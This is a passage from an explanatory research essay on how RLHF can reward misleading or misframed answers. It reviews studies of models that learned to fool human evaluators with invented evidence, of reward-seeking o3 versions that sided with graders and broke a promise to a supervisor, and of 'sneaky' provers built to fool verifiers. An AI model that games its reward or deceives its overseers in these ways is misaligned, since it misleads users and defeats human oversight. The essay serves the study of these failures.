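The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

1. A model answers many questions, and people score the answers or pick the better of two.
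2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts, because people can't judge every answer that training requires.
3. The first model writes more answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. The training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

This process doesn't directly check whether an answer is right. A wrong answer that evaluators accept gets the same reward as a right one, while the wrong answers they catch become rarer.

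Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the rate at which evaluators accept it, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Kind of answer | How often evaluators accept it | Share before training | Share after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 30% | 59% |
| Wrong, with a visible slip | 20% | 40% | 1% |
| Misframed, with sound steps | 70% | 30% | 40% |

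Training nearly doubles accuracy, but it also raises the false acceptance rate from 41% to 68%, even though evaluators treat each kind of answer exactly as before. Evaluators catch slips, so training removes them, and almost every wrong answer that remains is misframed. If the model could not solve any of the problems, 97% of its answers would be misframed after three rounds.

Nobody seems to have measured how well misframed answers convince evaluators in real training. We expect them to do it well because sound steps give evaluators less to object to, and because a misread problem is often easier, which lets the model write a cleaner solution.

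The example also assumes that misframing is a habit the model can carry over to new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what carried over in 814 training runs that taught small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Individual wrong answers mostly didn't carry over. On the training questions, AI judges rewarded wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but the gap was only 3 points on new questions.

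The form of an answer did spread, and so did a grader's doubts about a type of question. When Yue and Vance changed a grader's verdicts on 12 training answers, all about capitals of former states, one model went from refusing to name 5% of such capitals on new questions to refusing 90%. So rewarding the clinic's 20% once would probably do little harm. A general habit of averaging everyone, or of choosing the easier reading of a vague word, seems more likely to spread, though Yue and Vance did not test habits of that kind.

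### Approval without better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training models on approval leads them to mislead real people. It used two models with about seven billion parameters, which are small and old by late-2026 standards.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

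The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
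|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed. If we treat it as constant, we can use the table to estimate how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Per 100 outputs, let x be the increase in wrong outputs that evaluators approved, and y the increase in right ones. Then approval rises by x + y and errors rise by x − y. For programming, x + y = 14.3 and x − y = 14.4, so essentially all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward, about eight of the nine extra approvals went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones.

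Evaluators therefore became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They don't seem to have been careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests the flawed reward was the main cause.

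### What the misleading outputs looked like

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant when arguing for a wrong answer. After training, it argued consistently and backed its choice with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Training also made the programs harder to read, with fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually look for. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

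None of the printed examples clearly shows a sound answer to a different question. The reading task made such an answer unlikely because the model had to choose between two answers to the original question. In the closest example, the question was what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers' funds would increase. As evidence, it gave estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Those figures are about national economies, not publishers' funds, but the evaluator agreed and mentioned the statistics.

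In another pair of arguments, an evaluator checked whether the answer addressed the question, which was how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones. The untrained model replied that hybrids mix two types of open access, and the evaluator objected that this "is not the difference between them". The trained model chose the same wrong answer but presented its argument as a contrast between the two kinds of journal, and evaluators found the logic reasonable. In this case, training seems to have removed the mismatch between argument and question that had revealed the answer was wrong.

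The programming reward may have encouraged something closer to misframing. A program that handles only simple inputs solves a narrower problem than the one assigned, but it would earn the same reward as a full solution. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong programs correctly solved a simpler version of the problem.

### The dispute over the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code behind these results. During training, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to be right.

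With a newer model, full passages and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the code for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that training.

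The original researchers replied to the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, in its forum version. They argued that many developers also cut long inputs, and that a reward model without the passage is like a person with no time to read it. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects of this size, but not the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. A reward model that lacks essential information is also realistic for some misframed answers. If nobody has written down where the clinic's waits begin, neither an evaluator nor a reward model can reward the right choice, even with the whole prompt.

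Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern with a judge that was given the whole problem. A small Qwen3 model answered school word problems, judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known answer, acceptance did not significantly outpace accuracy.

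Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it has less room to grow if a model is usually right. When the model could reason first and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was about 9 points instead of 74.

Zhou also found that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but one made to commit to its own answer before using the model's accepted only 1.2%. Committing first should also help with many misframed answers, because a judge that reads the question correctly will usually reach a different result. It would not help if the judge misread the question in the same way as the model.

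### Models that aim for the grader's approval

The selection described so far can happen even if a model knows nothing about its evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call reward-seeking, where a model does act on beliefs about what its grader wants. This is hard to detect because a model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to help the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

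The researchers therefore created conflicts between the grader's preferences and users' preferences. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If both copies use the style preferred by the grader in their own documents, that is evidence that the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

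On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

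One example that Højmark and colleagues picked out resembles deliberate misframing. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model stated in its reasoning that it would satisfy the grader, so anyone reading the trace could have caught it. Reading the trace won't always reveal this motive. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any such reasoning in the trace.

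Choosing a coding style is very different from misreading a question, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. The study shows that training can make a model more responsive to its grader. It doesn't show how often released models answer the grader's question instead of the user's.

### Training for checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school word problems whose answers were known. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included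 the latest solutions, so tricks that had worked before became less useful.

Ideally, the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts (*completeness*), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whatever the sneaky prover tries (*soundness*). Real models only approximate this, but the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool later verifiers.

To see whether people benefited, the researchers collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution. When the prover trained only to get the right final answer, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, which eventually became largely unintelligible. When the prover trained with the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round. By the end, they did about as well as with the original model's solutions, although the trained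 model solved many more problems.

People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. That result comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

The main drawback was lower accuracy, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put at about 60% for the checkable prover, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. They split the work between a solver and a "translator" that rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. With small models, the translator's solutions were 56.9% accurate and the solver's 57.0%, while a single prover trained in the older way reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

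In principle, this training should make the verifier better at checking whether a solution answers the question asked, as well as whether its steps are right. The verifier is given the problem, and its training labels depend on whether the final answer is right, so the training favors rejecting a sound solution to a misread problem. The training can also reward the sneaky prover for producing such solutions. In one solution that fooled the verifier late in training, the sneaky prover had translated the problem's words into the wrong equations.

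But Kirchner and colleagues did not report how often verifiers or people caught misreadings separately from how often they caught slips. They also asked people to focus on "mathematical correctness" and told them they did not need to solve the problem themselves, which may have steered them towards checking the steps. Sorting the sneaky solutions by type of error would show whether people got better at catching both.

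Unstated conditions are harder to handle, because training requires the right answer to the intended problem. If someone had read the published statement of Erdős-75 literally and labelled Aletheia's proof correct, the verifier would have learned to accept the proof.
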